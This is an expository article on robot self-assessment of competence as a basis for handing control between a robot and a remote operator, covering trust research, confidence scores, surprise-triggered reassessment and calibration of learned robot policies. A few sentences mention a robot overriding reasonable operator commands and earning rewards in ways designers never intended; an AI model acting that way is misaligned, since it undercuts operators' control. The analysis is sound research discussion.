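# Robot self-assessment of competence as a basis for handing off control

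## Two signals for deciding who is in control

Many mobile robots can drive themselves and can also take steering commands from a remote operator. A person or a rule has to decide which of the two drives at any moment. That decision could be based on the robot's estimate of its own chance of success or on the operator's trust in the robot.

*Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance* (Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed, 2022) describes a ground vehicle that has to cross terrain with craters and debris while an operator supervises it from a command centre elsewhere. The vehicle's sensors give a clear picture of the obstacles around it, but the data link may be too narrow to send the whole picture, so the operator may have to decide who drives with a poorer view than the vehicle has. The operator can let the vehicle drive itself, or switch to teleoperation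 (remote driving over a high-bandwidth link), steer through the worst of the ground and then give control back. If the operator chooses wrongly, the vehicle can be lost and the mission can fail. In the paper's grid-world experiment, which is based on this case, debris throws the robot off course only when it is driving itself, whereas a crater ends the run no matter who is driving. The better driver can therefore change from one patch of ground to the next.

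A handoff is a transfer of control from robot to person, or back. It changes the robot's level of autonomy, meaning how much the robot may do without a person's approval or action. The grid world has two levels, manual and automatic. Other systems have more, and *Tele-Traversability* (2026), a paper on how remotely operated ground robots should judge terrain, distinguishes four. In direct teleoperation, the operator sends speed and steering commands and the robot only reports back. Safeguarded teleoperation adds safety limits that the robot enforces. In shared control, the operator gives a direction or an intent and the robot works out the motion. In supervised autonomy, the robot drives while the operator watches. A handoff can therefore be partial, moving control between intermediate levels. Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir (2024), in *Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment*,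 note that some systems let the operator change the level, some let the robot change it and some let both. They add that the level may depend on the quality of the data link, the robot's competence or the supervisor's trust.

### Competence, trust and reliance

Competence is how far a robot can meet a stated standard on a given task in a given situation. An evaluator sets this competency standard by saying what outcome is good enough, such as reaching the far side within sixty seconds or reaching it at all. A robot may meet the second standard but not the first on the same ground. Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) add in *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* that competence in a specific situation depends heavily on assumptions that engineers made when designing and building the system. If the engineers assumed dry gravel, rain can take the robot outside its competence even if nothing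 breaks. Competence is in this sense a fact about the robot in a situation and doesn't depend on what anyone thinks of it.

Perceived competence is what people think a robot can do, and Israelsen and colleagues warn that this can differ from what the robot can actually do. They argue that people are good at inferring from one performance what else another person can do, but that the same habit misleads them about machines, which succeed and fail in unfamiliar ways.

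Self-assessment is the robot's own estimate of its competence. *Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment Using Assumption-Alignment Tracking*, by Cao, Gautam and colleagues, explains that the robot can make this estimate before, during or after a task. The timing matters for handoffs because an estimate made before departure is out of date once debris falls across the route. Computing the estimate doesn't require awareness or feeling, and the result can be checked against what then happens.

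Trust is harder to define. Operator trust is roughly the operator's willingness to depend on the robot, and researchers measure it by questionnaire or infer it from behaviour. In *Trust in automation*, a review that spans psychology, sociology and engineering, Lee and See found that some researchers treated trust as an expectation, others as a willingness to be vulnerable, and others as the vulnerable state itself. Lee and See propose that beliefs about the automation feed an attitude, which shapes an intention, which leads to behaviour if circumstances allow. They call the attitude trust and the behaviour reliance. In the crater case, that behaviour is leaving the vehicle in control or taking over.

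The distinction matters in practice because trust does not always lead to reliance. An operator may trust the automation fully and still drive by hand because there is no time to engage it or engaging it is not worth the effort. Workload and the operator's confidence in their own skill also affect the choice. Lee and See write that trust "guides, but does not completely determine, reliance".

A person's trust can also fail to match what the system can do. Lee and See call it overtrust when trust exceeds the system's capabilities and distrust when it falls short. They pair overtrust with misuse, which is relying on automation when it doesn't merit it, and distrust with disuse, which is rejecting automation that works. As an example of misuse, they cite the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, who did not intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned and let the ship drift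 off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. An example of disuse is some paper-mill operators' refusal to use automatic controllers. In handoffs between robot and person, the corresponding errors are the missed handoff, where the robot keeps control though the person would have done better, and the false handoff, where the robot gives up control though it would have done better itself.

### From the operator's trust to the robot's confidence

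Research in the 1990s focused on the operator's state of mind. Lee (1992), in *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, ran four experiments on a simulated pasteurization plant. Operators could choose between manual control and three automatic controllers, and they rated their trust in the controllers and their confidence in their own manual skill. A statistical model that combined the two ratings over time with each operator's standing bias for or against automation accounted for between 60.9% and 86.5% of the variance in the use of the three controllers. This close fit cannot be attributed to trust alone, and it does not show how often the operators chose well.

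Muir and Moray (1996), in *Trust in automation. Part II*, reported two further experiments, again using a simulated industrial process. Operators used the automation when they trusted it and did the work by hand when they distrusted it. Their trust depended mainly on how competent the automation seemed, and it fell at any sign of incompetence, even one that did not harm the output. Distrust of one function of a component spread to another function of the same component, but not to independent components. The more the operators trusted the automation, the less they monitored it. Muir and Moray concluded that trust ratings, together with the properties of the automation that produce trust, could help to predict and optimize the division of work between person and machine. *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence* (2025) still presents trust and self-confidence as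 governing decisions to rely on automation.

In 2015 Hutchins, Cummings, Draper and Hughes proposed that an autonomous system should have its own self-confidence, an estimate of its ability to meet the mission's goals, and that a display called the Trust Annunciator Panel should show it to the operator. Israelsen and Ahmed (2022) point out a weakness in *A Factor-Based Framework for Decision-Making Competency Self-Assessment*: experts had to assign the values beforehand for every scenario the system might meet. That is laborious even for a known route, and unworkable for a disaster site.

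A group at the University of Colorado Boulder developed a framework, Factorized Machine Self-Confidence, to automate the step. Machine self-confidence here means a self-assessment that software computes by scoring five things: how well the robot has interpreted its task, how well its model of the world fits reality, how good its planning algorithm is, what outcomes its plan is likely to produce, and how it has fared on similar tasks before. The software uses information the robot already generates when it sets up and solves the task. For the outcome score, it simulates the task many times and weighs the results that beat the competency standard against those that fall short.

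In January 2019 DARPA (2019), the research agency of the US Department of Defense, announced a funding programme called Competency-Aware Machine Learning. DARPA said that autonomous systems give their human partners no real-time feedback when a change of weather or lighting alters what they can do. DARPA's *CAML*, the programme's page, adds that learning systems can perform well in contexts like those they learned in, but cannot communicate how likely they are to succeed under specific conditions. A difference between the situations a system was built or tested on and those it now meets is called a distribution shift, and this is when an operator most needs a warning. One award under the programme, worth $3.9 million according to CU Boulder's *Solving AI's (over)confidence problem*, went to a team led by the Draper Laboratory that included the Colorado group and the University of Texas at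 Austin. Eric Frew, one of the Colorado investigators, illustrated the decision with an example in which somebody must choose whether to send a package of medicine by drone or by a car that takes three times as long.

In nearly all of this work, the robot gives a person its estimate of its own competence, and the person decides. Self-assessment entered the field as an aid to the operator's trust. DARPA expected competence-aware machines to raise trust and improve teamwork. Jiangying Zhou of DARPA, quoted by OODA Loop, hoped the human partner could "make a more informed choice".

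Designers can also connect either signal to control directly. Svegliato, Wray and colleagues proposed an introspective model, learned and updated through experience, that determines how far a semi-autonomous system may act alone. Trust-gated control instead raises or lowers the robot's autonomy with the operator's estimated trust. *Human Trust-based Feedback Control* (Akash, McMahon and colleagues, 2020) describes a related decision aid that infers trust from whether people follow its recommendations and adjusts how much information it shows them. Since either signal can be connected to control, designers have to choose between them or find a way to use both.

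### The argument for replacing trust

The case for letting self-assessment take over from trust has four premises.

1. Control should go to whichever party is likelier to succeed in the present situation, once costs are counted.
2. The robot can estimate its own chance of success there well enough.
3. The operator's trust estimates that chance less well.
4. A person who receives control can take it up and do better.

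The conclusion is that the robot's self-assessment should decide who holds control, and that the operator's trust should drop out of the decision.

The qualification about costs in the first premise does real work. In the grid-world experiment participants started each task with 5 points. They lost 5 for a failure and 0.1 for every step they drove by hand, and the score could not go below zero. Suppose that the only danger on a route is a stretch of ten steps, and that the operator is certain to get through it by hand. Driving it costs 1 point and leaves 4. If the robot drives and fails with probability $p$, the expected score is $5(1-p)$. Taking over pays only when

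$$4 > 5(1-p), \quad \text{that is, when } p > 0.2.$$

At a 10% risk of failure, the operator should leave the robot in control even though the operator is the safer driver, and taking over would be a false handoff. At 30%, the operator should take over, and failing to do so would be a missed handoff. The risk threshold for taking over would be lower if losing the robot cost more or if the operator had nothing else to do.

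"Well enough" in the second premise means that the robot's confidence must be calibrated and must distinguish situations where it is more likely to succeed from those where it is less likely to. Calibration is the agreement between stated confidence and observed success, so about 80% of the tasks to which the robot gives 80% confidence should succeed. A robot that reported 80% everywhere and succeeded four times in five overall would be perfectly calibrated, but its reports would not help anyone decide which stretch to hand over. Israelsen and Ahmed are optimistic because of an analogy with the Kalman filter, a standard algorithm for estimating a changing quantity, such as a vehicle's position, from noisy measurements. The filter computes the likely size of its own error along with each estimate, and engineers can test that figure against simulations and real sensor data. Planning software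 also works with explicit probabilities, so they think it should be able to support a similar calculation. They add that the resulting score must truly reflect how well the robot's models, data and algorithms fit the task.

The third premise is that the robot's estimate is a better guide to competence than trust is, which can hold even though trust may be a decent guide. The premise also treats trust as a kind of forecast of performance. This is not quite what Lee and See mean by an attitude, but any scheme that sets the level of autonomy by trust uses it in much that way. Muir and Moray's finding that harmless faults reduced trust makes the premise initially plausible, since a fault that doesn't affect performance should have little effect on a forecast of performance.

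The fourth premise concerns the operator. The first premise compares the robot with the operator, but a low score for the robot does not measure how well the operator would do. The operator in the command centre has a narrower view of the ground, may have been watching something else, and needs time to find out what the vehicle is doing. The argument requires that, despite these disadvantages, the operator's chance of success still exceed the robot's by enough to outweigh the drawbacks of switching control.

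The rival conclusion is that the two signals should complement each other. Even if the robot's estimate is the more accurate of the two, the other signal can still add information if its errors occur in different situations. For example, the vehicle's sensors may detect loose stones that don't appear on the operator's screen, while the operator may have heard that the ground ahead collapsed an hour ago, which the vehicle's model of the world does not include. *Tele-Traversability* takes a similar position on terrain. A robot that acts only on its own assessment may override reasonable commands, so the paper proposes a measure that mediates between the robot's reading of feasibility and risk and the operator's perception of the terrain and tolerance for risk. Conlon and colleagues tested a simpler form, in which the robot reports its confidence and the operator, still influenced by trust in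 the robot, makes the decision.

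## Confidence computed from the robot's own model of the task

The Colorado group's framework, Factorized Machine Self-Confidence, is meant to give the robot the estimate that the argument's second premise requires. It computes this estimate from the model the robot already uses for planning.

### The delivery truck and its model

Israelsen and colleagues explain the framework using the example of a truck that delivers doughnuts through a road network while a motorcycle gang tries to intercept it. Sensors along the roads give some indication of where the gang is. A dispatcher can approve the delivery or cancel it before it starts, but cannot steer the truck and has no detailed knowledge of its software.

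The truck's planner treats the delivery as a Markov decision process, a standard mathematical description of a series of choices whose results depend partly on chance. Its states are the possible combinations of truck and gang locations. Its actions are going straight, turning left or right, going back and staying put. A transition model gives the probability of each next state for every state and action. A reward function assigns a number to each step. The truck loses 100 for every step it spends on the road, loses 1,000 if the gang catches it and gains 1,000 when it arrives. "Markov" means that the probabilities for the next state depend only on the present state and action, not on how the truck got there.

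A policy is a rule that gives an action for every state. The planner looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward,

$$V(s)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}r_t\Big],$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and the discount factor $\gamma$, which is below 1, makes later rewards count for less. On a small road network the planner can find the best policy exactly. A large one has too many states to search, so the planner uses an approximation such as Monte Carlo tree search, which samples possible futures from the present state down to a limited depth. Either way, the truck's computer ends up with a policy and a model of how the roads and the gang respond to it, and that is enough to simulate the delivery before the truck moves.

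### Five indicators, two of them complete

Each of the five things that the framework scores has its own indicator, and each indicator should respond to different changes in the delivery:

- Alignment with user intent should fall when the software has had to work out the dispatcher's wishes from ordinary language, because the translation into states and rewards may be faulty.
- Model validity should rise when the transition model divides time and space more finely.
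- Solver quality, the score for the planning algorithm, should rise when tree search can take more samples.
- Expected outcome should fall when the dispatcher adds a detour or shortens the deadline.
- Past experience should be low on a first delivery, however good the model looks.

Israelsen and colleagues fully work out only solver quality and expected outcome. The other three are harder because they concern decisions people made when setting up the problem, and there is seldom a number to compare those decisions with.

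Alignment with user intent, for example, depends on whether the rewards rank outcomes as the user would and whether the states and actions include everything that matters to the job. Existing methods for inferring a person's preferences from their behaviour could help with the first question, but Israelsen and colleagues know of no technique that can answer the second. Many different sets of states and rewards can describe the same task equally well, so an indicator of alignment would also have to give them all the same score.

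Past experience is hard to use for a different reason, which the paper illustrates with fuel prices. If fuel becomes expensive, the gang may give up chases early, or it may stop chasing and wait in ambush where escape is hard. The truck's model doesn't include fuel prices. Another delivery company's drivers might know about the ambushes, but a designer would need a way to turn their knowledge into a number relevant to this truck's next run.

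Model validity looks easier to assess, because statisticians have long had tests of how well a model fits data. Given logs of the truck's past deliveries, one can calculate how plausible it is that the transition model would have produced them. But there are no logs before the first delivery in a new road network. Suitable tests also remain an open problem if the model is a neural network or a simulator, with no explicit table of probabilities.

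### The outcome score

Israelsen and colleagues argue against using the planner's own figure $V$ as a measure of confidence. $V$ is an average, so a route that nearly always goes fairly well can have the same $V$ as a route that ends either in a quick arrival or in capture. The scale of the rewards is also arbitrary. Engineers can multiply every reward by ten without changing what the truck does, and in practice they adjust the rewards until the truck behaves as they want. A dispatcher therefore learns little from a $V$ of 400. A useful score has to compare the results with a standard set outside the planner.

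To compute it, the software simulates the policy $N$ times. Let $z_i$ be the total reward in run $i$, without discounting, and let $z^*$ be the lowest total that the evaluator will accept. Then

$$\text{UPM}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max(z_i-z^*,\,0),\qquad \text{LPM}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max(z^*-z_i,\,0).$$

UPM, the upper partial moment, is the average excess above the standard, and LPM, the lower partial moment, is the average shortfall below it. Both averages are over all the runs, so a run that beats the standard adds zero to the shortfall. Financial analysts use the ratio UPM/LPM to compare investments. The ratio equals 1 when excess and shortfall balance, but it has no upper limit, which makes it awkward to report to a person. Israelsen and colleagues therefore put its logarithm through an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1. In the simplest case the score is

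$$I_O=\frac{2}{1+e^{-\log(\text{UPM}/\text{LPM})}}-1 .$$

Since $e^{-\log(\text{UPM}/\text{LPM})}$ is just LPM/UPM, this reduces to

$$I_O=\frac{\text{UPM}-\text{LPM}}{\text{UPM}+\text{LPM}} .$$

The score is 1 if every simulated run beats the standard and −1 if every run falls short of it.

Suppose that 80% of runs return +10 and 20% return −30. With a standard of 0, the average excess is $0.8\times10=8$ and the average shortfall is $0.2\times30=6$, so

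$$I_O=\frac{8-6}{8+6}\approx 0.14 .$$

With a standard of 5, the successful runs beat it by only 5 and the failures miss it by 35. The average excess is now 4 and the average shortfall 7, so

$$I_O=\frac{4-7}{4+7}\approx -0.27 .$$

The robot's chance of beating the standard is 80% in both cases. The score is therefore not a probability of success, and reading it as one would mislead an operator. A robot can score well with a poor chance of success. In one of the paper's examples, half the runs return +25 and half return −5. With a standard of 0, the score is about 0.67, although the robot succeeds only half the time.

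The score also depends on who sets the standard. For the truck, Israelsen and colleagues say this could be the dispatcher, the owner of the bakery, an engineer or a city official, and these people may well want different things from the same delivery. In their 2022 user study, Conlon and colleagues turned scores between −1 and 1 into five phrases from "very bad" to "very good". With those bands, the change of standard in the example would change the confidence the operator reads from "fair" to "bad".

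Subtracting LPM from UPM leaves the mean result minus the standard, so the score is positive when the mean is above the standard and negative when it is below. In the example, the mean of 2 gives a positive score for a standard of 0 and a negative score for a standard of 5. Rare disasters affect the sign only by lowering the mean. The rest of the distribution affects how far the score is from zero. Israelsen and colleagues acknowledge a related limitation, which is that a moderately positive score may mean likely small gains with a remote chance of a large loss, or likely small losses with a remote chance of a very large gain. An operator would probably want to treat those two situations differently. The researchers suggest raising the margins to a higher power, or calculating the score for a range of standards to obtain a profile of the robot's confidence.

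A designer who wants a probability can count runs instead of averaging margins. The ratio then becomes the odds of meeting the standard, and the same transformation gives $2p-1$, where $p$ is the share of runs that meet it. In the example this is 0.6 under both standards. Counting runs fits the first premise better when success is all or nothing, because the break-even risk in the grid-world example was a probability of failure. However, it loses information about how badly runs fail.

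Counting runs also makes the forecast easier to test. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the robot's predicted probability of success and the result, recorded as 1 for success and 0 for failure, so lower is better. Israelsen and colleagues cite earlier work by the group that used the score to check outcome assessments. If two trucks escape the gang equally often, one whose simulations closely predict that rate gets a better score than one that is overconfident or underconfident. A truck that nearly always fails can also score well if it predicts this, because the score measures the accuracy of the forecast rather than the quality of the driving.

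In the truck simulations, a standard of 0 means the truck has to arrive uncaught within ten steps, because arriving adds 1,000 points and each step subtracts 100. Israelsen and colleagues simulated 10,000 runs on one typical road network with the best possible policy. The gang caught the truck slightly more often than the truck arrived, and the outcome score was below zero. Better planning could not have raised the score, since the difficulty came from the roads and the starting positions. On three further networks, with 1,000 runs each, confidence was higher when the layout gave the truck more ways to escape. These results show that the score moves in the right direction as the task gets easier, but they don't show that it is calibrated, which would require comparing predicted with observed success.

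The simulations also show how much the score's meaning depends on what it counts. Because the truck is penalized for every step on the road, the best policy takes risks to arrive sooner. Israelsen and colleagues note that the score therefore mostly reflects how well the truck can arrive quickly and doesn't properly account for how well it can evade the gang. A generalized version of the score avoids some of this problem by ranking the outcomes directly. Conlon and colleagues give the example of a person who wants a task done within 60 seconds, so finishing in 65 seconds ranks below finishing in 45. They put the result on a scale from 0 to 1, which makes it look even more like a probability, although the size of the margins still affects it.

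### Solver quality

A low outcome score can come from an unfinished plan as well as from a hard task. Israelsen and colleagues reran the easiest of their three road networks with a planner that had not finished its calculation. Every simulated run ended below zero, and the score fell to −1. That was a correct forecast of what the truck would do with that plan, but the road network was still easy. In a handoff, the right response to such a score may be to give the planner another minute instead of calling the operator.

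A robot that could calculate the best policy would use it, so it would have no need to test its own policy against the best one. Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues (2018), in *Factorized Machine Self-Confidence for Decision-Making Agents*, instead proposed comparing the robot's policy with that of a trusted solver, a planning program that uses more time, memory or processing power than the robot has available. The 2025 paper develops this method. The trusted solver does not have to be perfect, as long as it sets a high enough standard.

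The engineers run the trusted solver in advance on a set of training tasks and record the rewards that its policies earn in simulation. They then train a surrogate, a statistical model that takes little compute, to predict those rewards from features of the task, such as the number of intersections and how reliably the truck goes where the planner sends it. The idea comes from computer science research that uses a hard problem's features to predict how long a program will take to solve it. When the truck meets a new road network, its computer simulates the truck's own policy and uses the surrogate to predict what the trusted solver would have earned there. It compares the two distributions of rewards by how much they overlap, which has the higher mean and how large the gap between the means is relative to the range of rewards seen in training. The result runs from 0 to 2, where 1 means that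 the truck's planner is about as good as the trusted solver.

Israelsen and colleagues first compared planners directly, without the surrogate. On a network of 13 intersections, tree searches that looked 6 to 10 steps ahead did about as well as the trusted solver, which looked 9 steps ahead. On a network of 45 intersections, the trusted solver looked 25 steps ahead. Only searches of 22 and 28 steps came close to it, and searches of 7 and 10 steps did very badly. A planner that is adequate in one place can therefore be inadequate in another without any malfunction, and its earlier successes would not reveal this.

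Surprisingly, on the larger network a search that looked one step ahead scored 0.83, well above searches that looked 4 to 19 steps ahead. The paper's tentative explanation is that the medium-length searches looked far enough ahead to make the truck hesitate, which lost it points at every step, while the one-step search did not.

For later tests the group trained a surrogate, made of two neural networks, on 341 randomly generated road networks. When the truck went where the planner sent it only a quarter of the time, a three-step search did slightly better than the surrogate predicted for the trusted solver, which looked eight steps ahead. When the truck did so three quarters of the time, the three-step search did slightly worse. So the trusted solver is not always the best choice, and a score above 1 can reflect a weakness in the benchmark. The method also describes each distribution of rewards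 by its mean and spread alone. Israelsen and colleagues concede that this can be a poor description of the truck's results, which often fall into two clumps, one for arrival and one for capture. The surrogate's predictions also deserve less weight for road networks unlike the 341 it was trained on.

### Reassessing during the task

Repeating the simulation at every step would keep the outcome score up to date as the ground changes, but could take more computing time than a small robot can spare. Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir (2023), in *Dynamic Competency Self-Assessment for Autonomous Agents*, proposed a cheap test for deciding when a repeat is worthwhile:

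1. Before departure, the software simulates the task, stores the predicted range of states for each time step and computes an outcome score from the same runs.
2. At each step of the real task, it compares what the sensors detect with the stored prediction for that step.
3. If the observation was improbable enough, it simulates the rest of the task again from the robot's present state, replaces the stored predictions and reports a new score. Otherwise the robot carries on.

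The comparison in the second step uses the surprise index, which is the total probability of all outcomes that were less likely under the model than the one observed. Suppose the model gives a 60% chance of seeing no craters at a certain point, 30% for one, 7% for two and 3% for three. If the robot sees one crater, the index is $0.07+0.03=0.10$. If it sees two, the index is 0.03. With a threshold of 0.05, seeing two craters triggers a reassessment, but seeing one doesn't.

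The robot also recomputes its score when conditions are better than expected. If its model predicted three craters and it finds none, the operator may learn that the robot can handle more than previously estimated. The method therefore helps prevent unnecessary handoffs as well as missed ones.

Some triggers will be false alarms. For a continuous quantity such as position, even a perfect model will produce an index below 0.05 on about one step in twenty. A false alarm uses some computing time and leaves the score roughly unchanged. Setting the threshold too low is a more serious mistake, because an outdated score then stays in place.

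The 2023 paper reports a test of the method in simulation, in which a robot had to deliver cargo to one of three goals on a grid of 50 by 50 squares. Craters damaged the robot, and dust made its movements erratic. The robot could detect both within ten squares, which left time to reassess before reaching them. One version of the robot picked a goal at random, another assessed its confidence once and headed for the goal with the highest score, and a third could also reassess and change its destination on the way. Each version attempted 100 deliveries where the obstacles stayed put and 100 where they moved after ten steps without the robot's knowledge.

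When the obstacles stayed put, both self-assessing versions made significantly more deliveries than the random one and did not differ from each other. When the obstacles moved, the version that could reassess did significantly better than both others. In a second experiment, the researchers added obstacles partway through some journeys and removed them from others, over 100 runs of each kind. The robot's confidence fell when obstacles were added and rose when they were removed.

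These results are encouraging, but the test conditions were favourable. The robot's model matched the simulated world's motion exactly and lacked only the new obstacles. Once the sensors had detected an obstacle, the model included it correctly and the new simulation could be trusted. If a robot's wheels slip more than its model allows for, the slipping will trigger a reassessment, but the new score will rest on the same error unless something also corrects the model. The experiment also measured a robot's choice of destination, with no person involved, so it offers only indirect support for using such scores in handoffs.

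In 2024 Conlon and colleagues applied the method to live robots as well as simulated ones, and presented the surprise index as a first version of the missing model-validity indicator. The designer lists the quantities to monitor, such as the robot's position, and the indicator takes the lowest surprise index among them. This makes the indicator usable during a task, although the list depends on how well the designer anticipates what may go wrong.

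Conlon, Acharya and colleagues (2025), in *Competency self-assessment for a learning-based autonomous aircraft system*, applied the generalized outcome score to an uncrewed aircraft on a surveillance mission with several targets. Like the operator of the ground vehicle in the crater field, the aircraft's supervisor may be unable to see it and may have only complex sensor data. They report that the score captured changes in the aircraft's ability to achieve the mission's most important outcomes. Extending the framework to learned systems makes it relevant to many more robots, but the model's validity is hardest to test in these systems.

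### Checking the assumptions instead

Assumption-alignment tracking, the approach of Gautam, Crandall, Goodrich and their colleagues, uses a set of checks to test during operation whether each of the engineers' design assumptions still holds. Each check returns yes or no. The truck's designers, for example, might have assumed that the truck fits on every road in the network and can clear ordinary potholes, that the roadside sensors locate the gang accurately, and that the onboard processor doesn't overheat.

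Israelsen and colleagues call an explicit list of assumptions a powerful starting point, but they object to relying on it for several reasons. A sophisticated robot may rest on a huge number of assumptions, and checking them all could take more computing than the decisions themselves. Designers cannot know in advance which assumptions will matter. The robot may succeed even when an assumption is false. For example, the truck may still get through if the gang's motorcycles break down. The robot can also go wrong when every assumption holds, by earning rewards in a way the designer never intended. Finally, before delegating a job, supervisors usually think about what a subordinate is likely to do rather than go through the subordinate's assumptions.

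The 2023 paper by Conlon and colleagues objects that assumption monitoring shows the robot's present condition but doesn't predict whether a fault will affect the outcome of the task. If a check on wheel grip fails, the operator still needs to know whether the rest of the route requires any grip. This matters for handoffs because the first premise compares chances of success, which a failed check doesn't provide.

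That objection seems right. The complaint about the number of assumptions is less decisive, because the Colorado framework has a version of the same problem. Somebody has to choose which quantities to monitor for surprise, and Israelsen and colleagues admit that an autonomous agent can at best detect what its designers built it to look for. Assumption checks also have an advantage over simulation. A thermometer will reveal that the truck's processor is overheating, but simulated deliveries won't if the truck's model has no variable for processor temperature. Israelsen and colleagues describe their approach as complementary to assumption tracking. A failed check could warn the operator not to rely much on the confidence score, even if nobody can yet say what the score should be.

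### When the model is wrong

The main difficulty for the second premise is that a score computed from a wrong model reflects the model's errors. Suppose the gang has switched from chasing to ambushing, but the truck's model still has it chasing. The truck gets through 90% of the time in the model but only 50% of the time on the real roads. After 10,000 simulated runs, the estimate will almost certainly lie within one percentage point of 90%. Further runs will bring it closer to 90%, because they reduce only the chance variation in the simulation. In the grid-world example, taking over was worthwhile once the risk of failure exceeded 20%. If the same threshold applied here, an operator who relied on the estimate would miss a needed handoff, leaving the robot in control at a real risk of 50%. A model that exaggerated the gang's abilities would cause false handoffs.

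The solver-quality indicator can't detect a wrong model, because the trusted solver plans inside the same model as the robot. A plan that is excellent under a wrong model still gets a top score. Israelsen and colleagues describe the indicators as a hierarchy in which the outcome score is reliable only if solver quality is good, and both are reliable only if the model is valid. The model-validity indicator is meant to detect a wrong model, but it is one of the unfinished ones. Israelsen and Ahmed noted in 2022 that the group had studied its two finished indicators assuming that the model described the task perfectly. The framework therefore supports the second premise where engineers have independent grounds to trust the model, but supports it much more weakly under a distribution shift.

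The surprise index fills part of the gap, but it needs observations, so it cannot correct a forecast before the robot sets out. It also depends on the robot's sensors. As Israelsen and colleagues acknowledge, the framework assumes that perception works and assesses only the decisions based on it. If a crater is missing from the robot's map and the camera also fails to detect it, the observation matches the prediction, so the robot does not reassess its confidence and drives on with its initial score.

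## Confidence estimates for learned robot policies

The doughnut truck's computer could simulate a delivery because engineers had given it a model of the roads and the gang. Many current robots have no such model of their surroundings. They run a vision-language-action model, a neural network that takes camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the wine bottle on the rack", and outputs the arm's next movement. The network learned this from recordings of people operating robots. It contains no table of states, transition probabilities and rewards, so unless its developers build a separate simulator, they cannot run the task 10,000 times beforehand and count the successes. An estimate of competence has to come from the probabilities the network assigns to its movements, from its internal activity, or from a record of how earlier attempts ended.

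### What the output probabilities measure

In *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Zollo and Zemel (2025) first estimate a robot's confidence from the model's output probabilities. Many of these models choose a movement much as a language model chooses a word. OpenVLA, for example, describes each movement with seven numbers, which cover the arm's position, its rotation and the gripper. For each number, the network gives a probability to every value on a fixed list, and the robot uses the most probable one. Zollo and Zemel average the probabilities of the seven chosen values, called tokens, and treat the result as the robot's confidence that it will complete the task.

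Training rewarded the network for matching the operator's next movement rather than for finishing the job. A high probability therefore means that the next movement is easy to predict, and the task may still be going badly.

A policy can assign low probability to an action that would still succeed. Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) point out in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* that there are several good ways to grasp a cup, and a network that divides its probability among them will look unsure although any of them would work. In *Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks*, Francis-Meretzki, Mutti and colleagues (2026) give the example of operators who open and close an empty gripper at random while the arm is moving. A network that imitates them faithfully will be very uncertain about the gripper at those moments, but that uncertainty has no effect on the task.

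High probability can be just as misleading. Once a glass has broken, the chance of success is zero, but Zollo and Zemel note that the network may still assign a high probability to its next movement.

Francis-Meretzki and colleagues measured how well such scores separate failed attempts from successful ones. They used ROC-AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen failure looks riskier than a randomly chosen success, so random guessing would score 50%. They tested on LIBERO-10, a set of ten long household tasks from LIBERO, a widely used simulated benchmark. OpenVLA's average action probability scored 48%, and its highest action probability 56%. For another model, UniVLA, the average probability scored only 40%, so failures tended to look safer than successes.

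### Calibration error

Expected calibration error measures how far stated confidence lies from observed success. An evaluator sorts attempts into groups with similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and success rate in each group, and averages the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{m}\frac{n_m}{N}\,\big|\,\text{success rate}_m-\text{average confidence}_m\big| .$$

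Here $n_m$ is the number of attempts in group $m$ and $N$ is the total. Suppose a robot makes 100 attempts. It reports 90% confidence on 50 of them and succeeds in 35, a rate of 70%. It reports 60% on the other 50 and succeeds in 30, which is exactly 60%. Then

$$\text{ECE}=0.5\times|0.70-0.90|+0.5\times|0.60-0.60|=0.10 .$$

The Brier score for the same attempts is 0.245. Of this, $0.5\times0.2^2=0.02$ comes from miscalibration, and the other 0.225 comes from the uncertainty that remains in the outcomes once the confidence is known. A robot that reported 65% every time would have a calibration error of zero and a Brier score of $0.65\times0.35\approx0.228$. Both are better than the first robot's, even though a constant report is no help to an operator. The constant report is therefore a useful benchmark, and several of the methods below fail to beat it in some tests.

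Zollo and Zemel tested four models on four groups of LIBERO tasks, with 500 simulated attempts for each pairing of model and task group, and recorded confidence before the first movement. OpenVLA and MolmoAct tended to be better calibrated on the task groups where they succeeded more often. UniVLA and NORA showed no clear trend. Zollo and Zemel suggest that this is because these two models' tokens are compressed codes that are less closely tied to individual movements.

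They conclude that simple token probabilities can already be informative, which seems hard to reconcile with ranking scores near 50%. Some of the disagreement comes from using different measures. Zollo and Zemel found that some, but not all, of the good calibration came from average confidence being close to the average success rate, which a policy could also achieve by reporting the same confidence every time.

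OpenVLA's calibration also changed during an attempt, improving sharply over the first half and then levelling off or getting worse. The gap in confidence between successes and failures was usually widest around the midpoint. Zollo and Zemel describe a hypothetical monitor for the wine-bottle task that would halt the robot if its confidence was in the lowest tenth for that stage of the task and the gripper was within a few inches of an object. In one attempt, the monitor would have stopped the arm before it knocked the bottle over. In another, confidence began low but recovered before the arm got close, and the robot succeeded. The monitor would also have interrupted a grasp in an attempt that went on to succeed.

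### Correcting the probabilities

A policy network's confidence depends on how the instruction is worded, and averaging it over several wordings can reduce calibration error with little extra computation. A language model writes 20 versions of the instruction, such as "lift the black bowl" for "pick up the black bowl", and the software computes a confidence for each and reports the average. The robot still acts on the original instruction. Zollo and Zemel found that this cut OpenVLA's calibration error by up to roughly 40%, with smaller and less consistent gains for the other models they tested.

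The other correction adapts Platt scaling, a standard method that fits a curve from raw confidence to observed success. Zollo and Zemel found that calibration error differed by up to a factor of two among the seven numbers that describe a movement. This is plausible, since nearly every recording includes the gripper opening or closing, while a large wrist rotation may be rare. They therefore fit a separate curve to each number $d$:

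$$\tilde c=\frac{1}{7}\sum_{d=1}^{7}\sigma(\alpha_d\,p_d+\beta_d),$$

where $p_d$ is the winning probability, $\sigma$ is an S-shaped function that returns a value between 0 and 1, and $\alpha_d$ and $\beta_d$ come from attempts whose outcome is known. They used a fifth of the attempts to fit the curves and the rest to test them. Separate curves lowered calibration error by almost 20% in some cases compared with a single curve.

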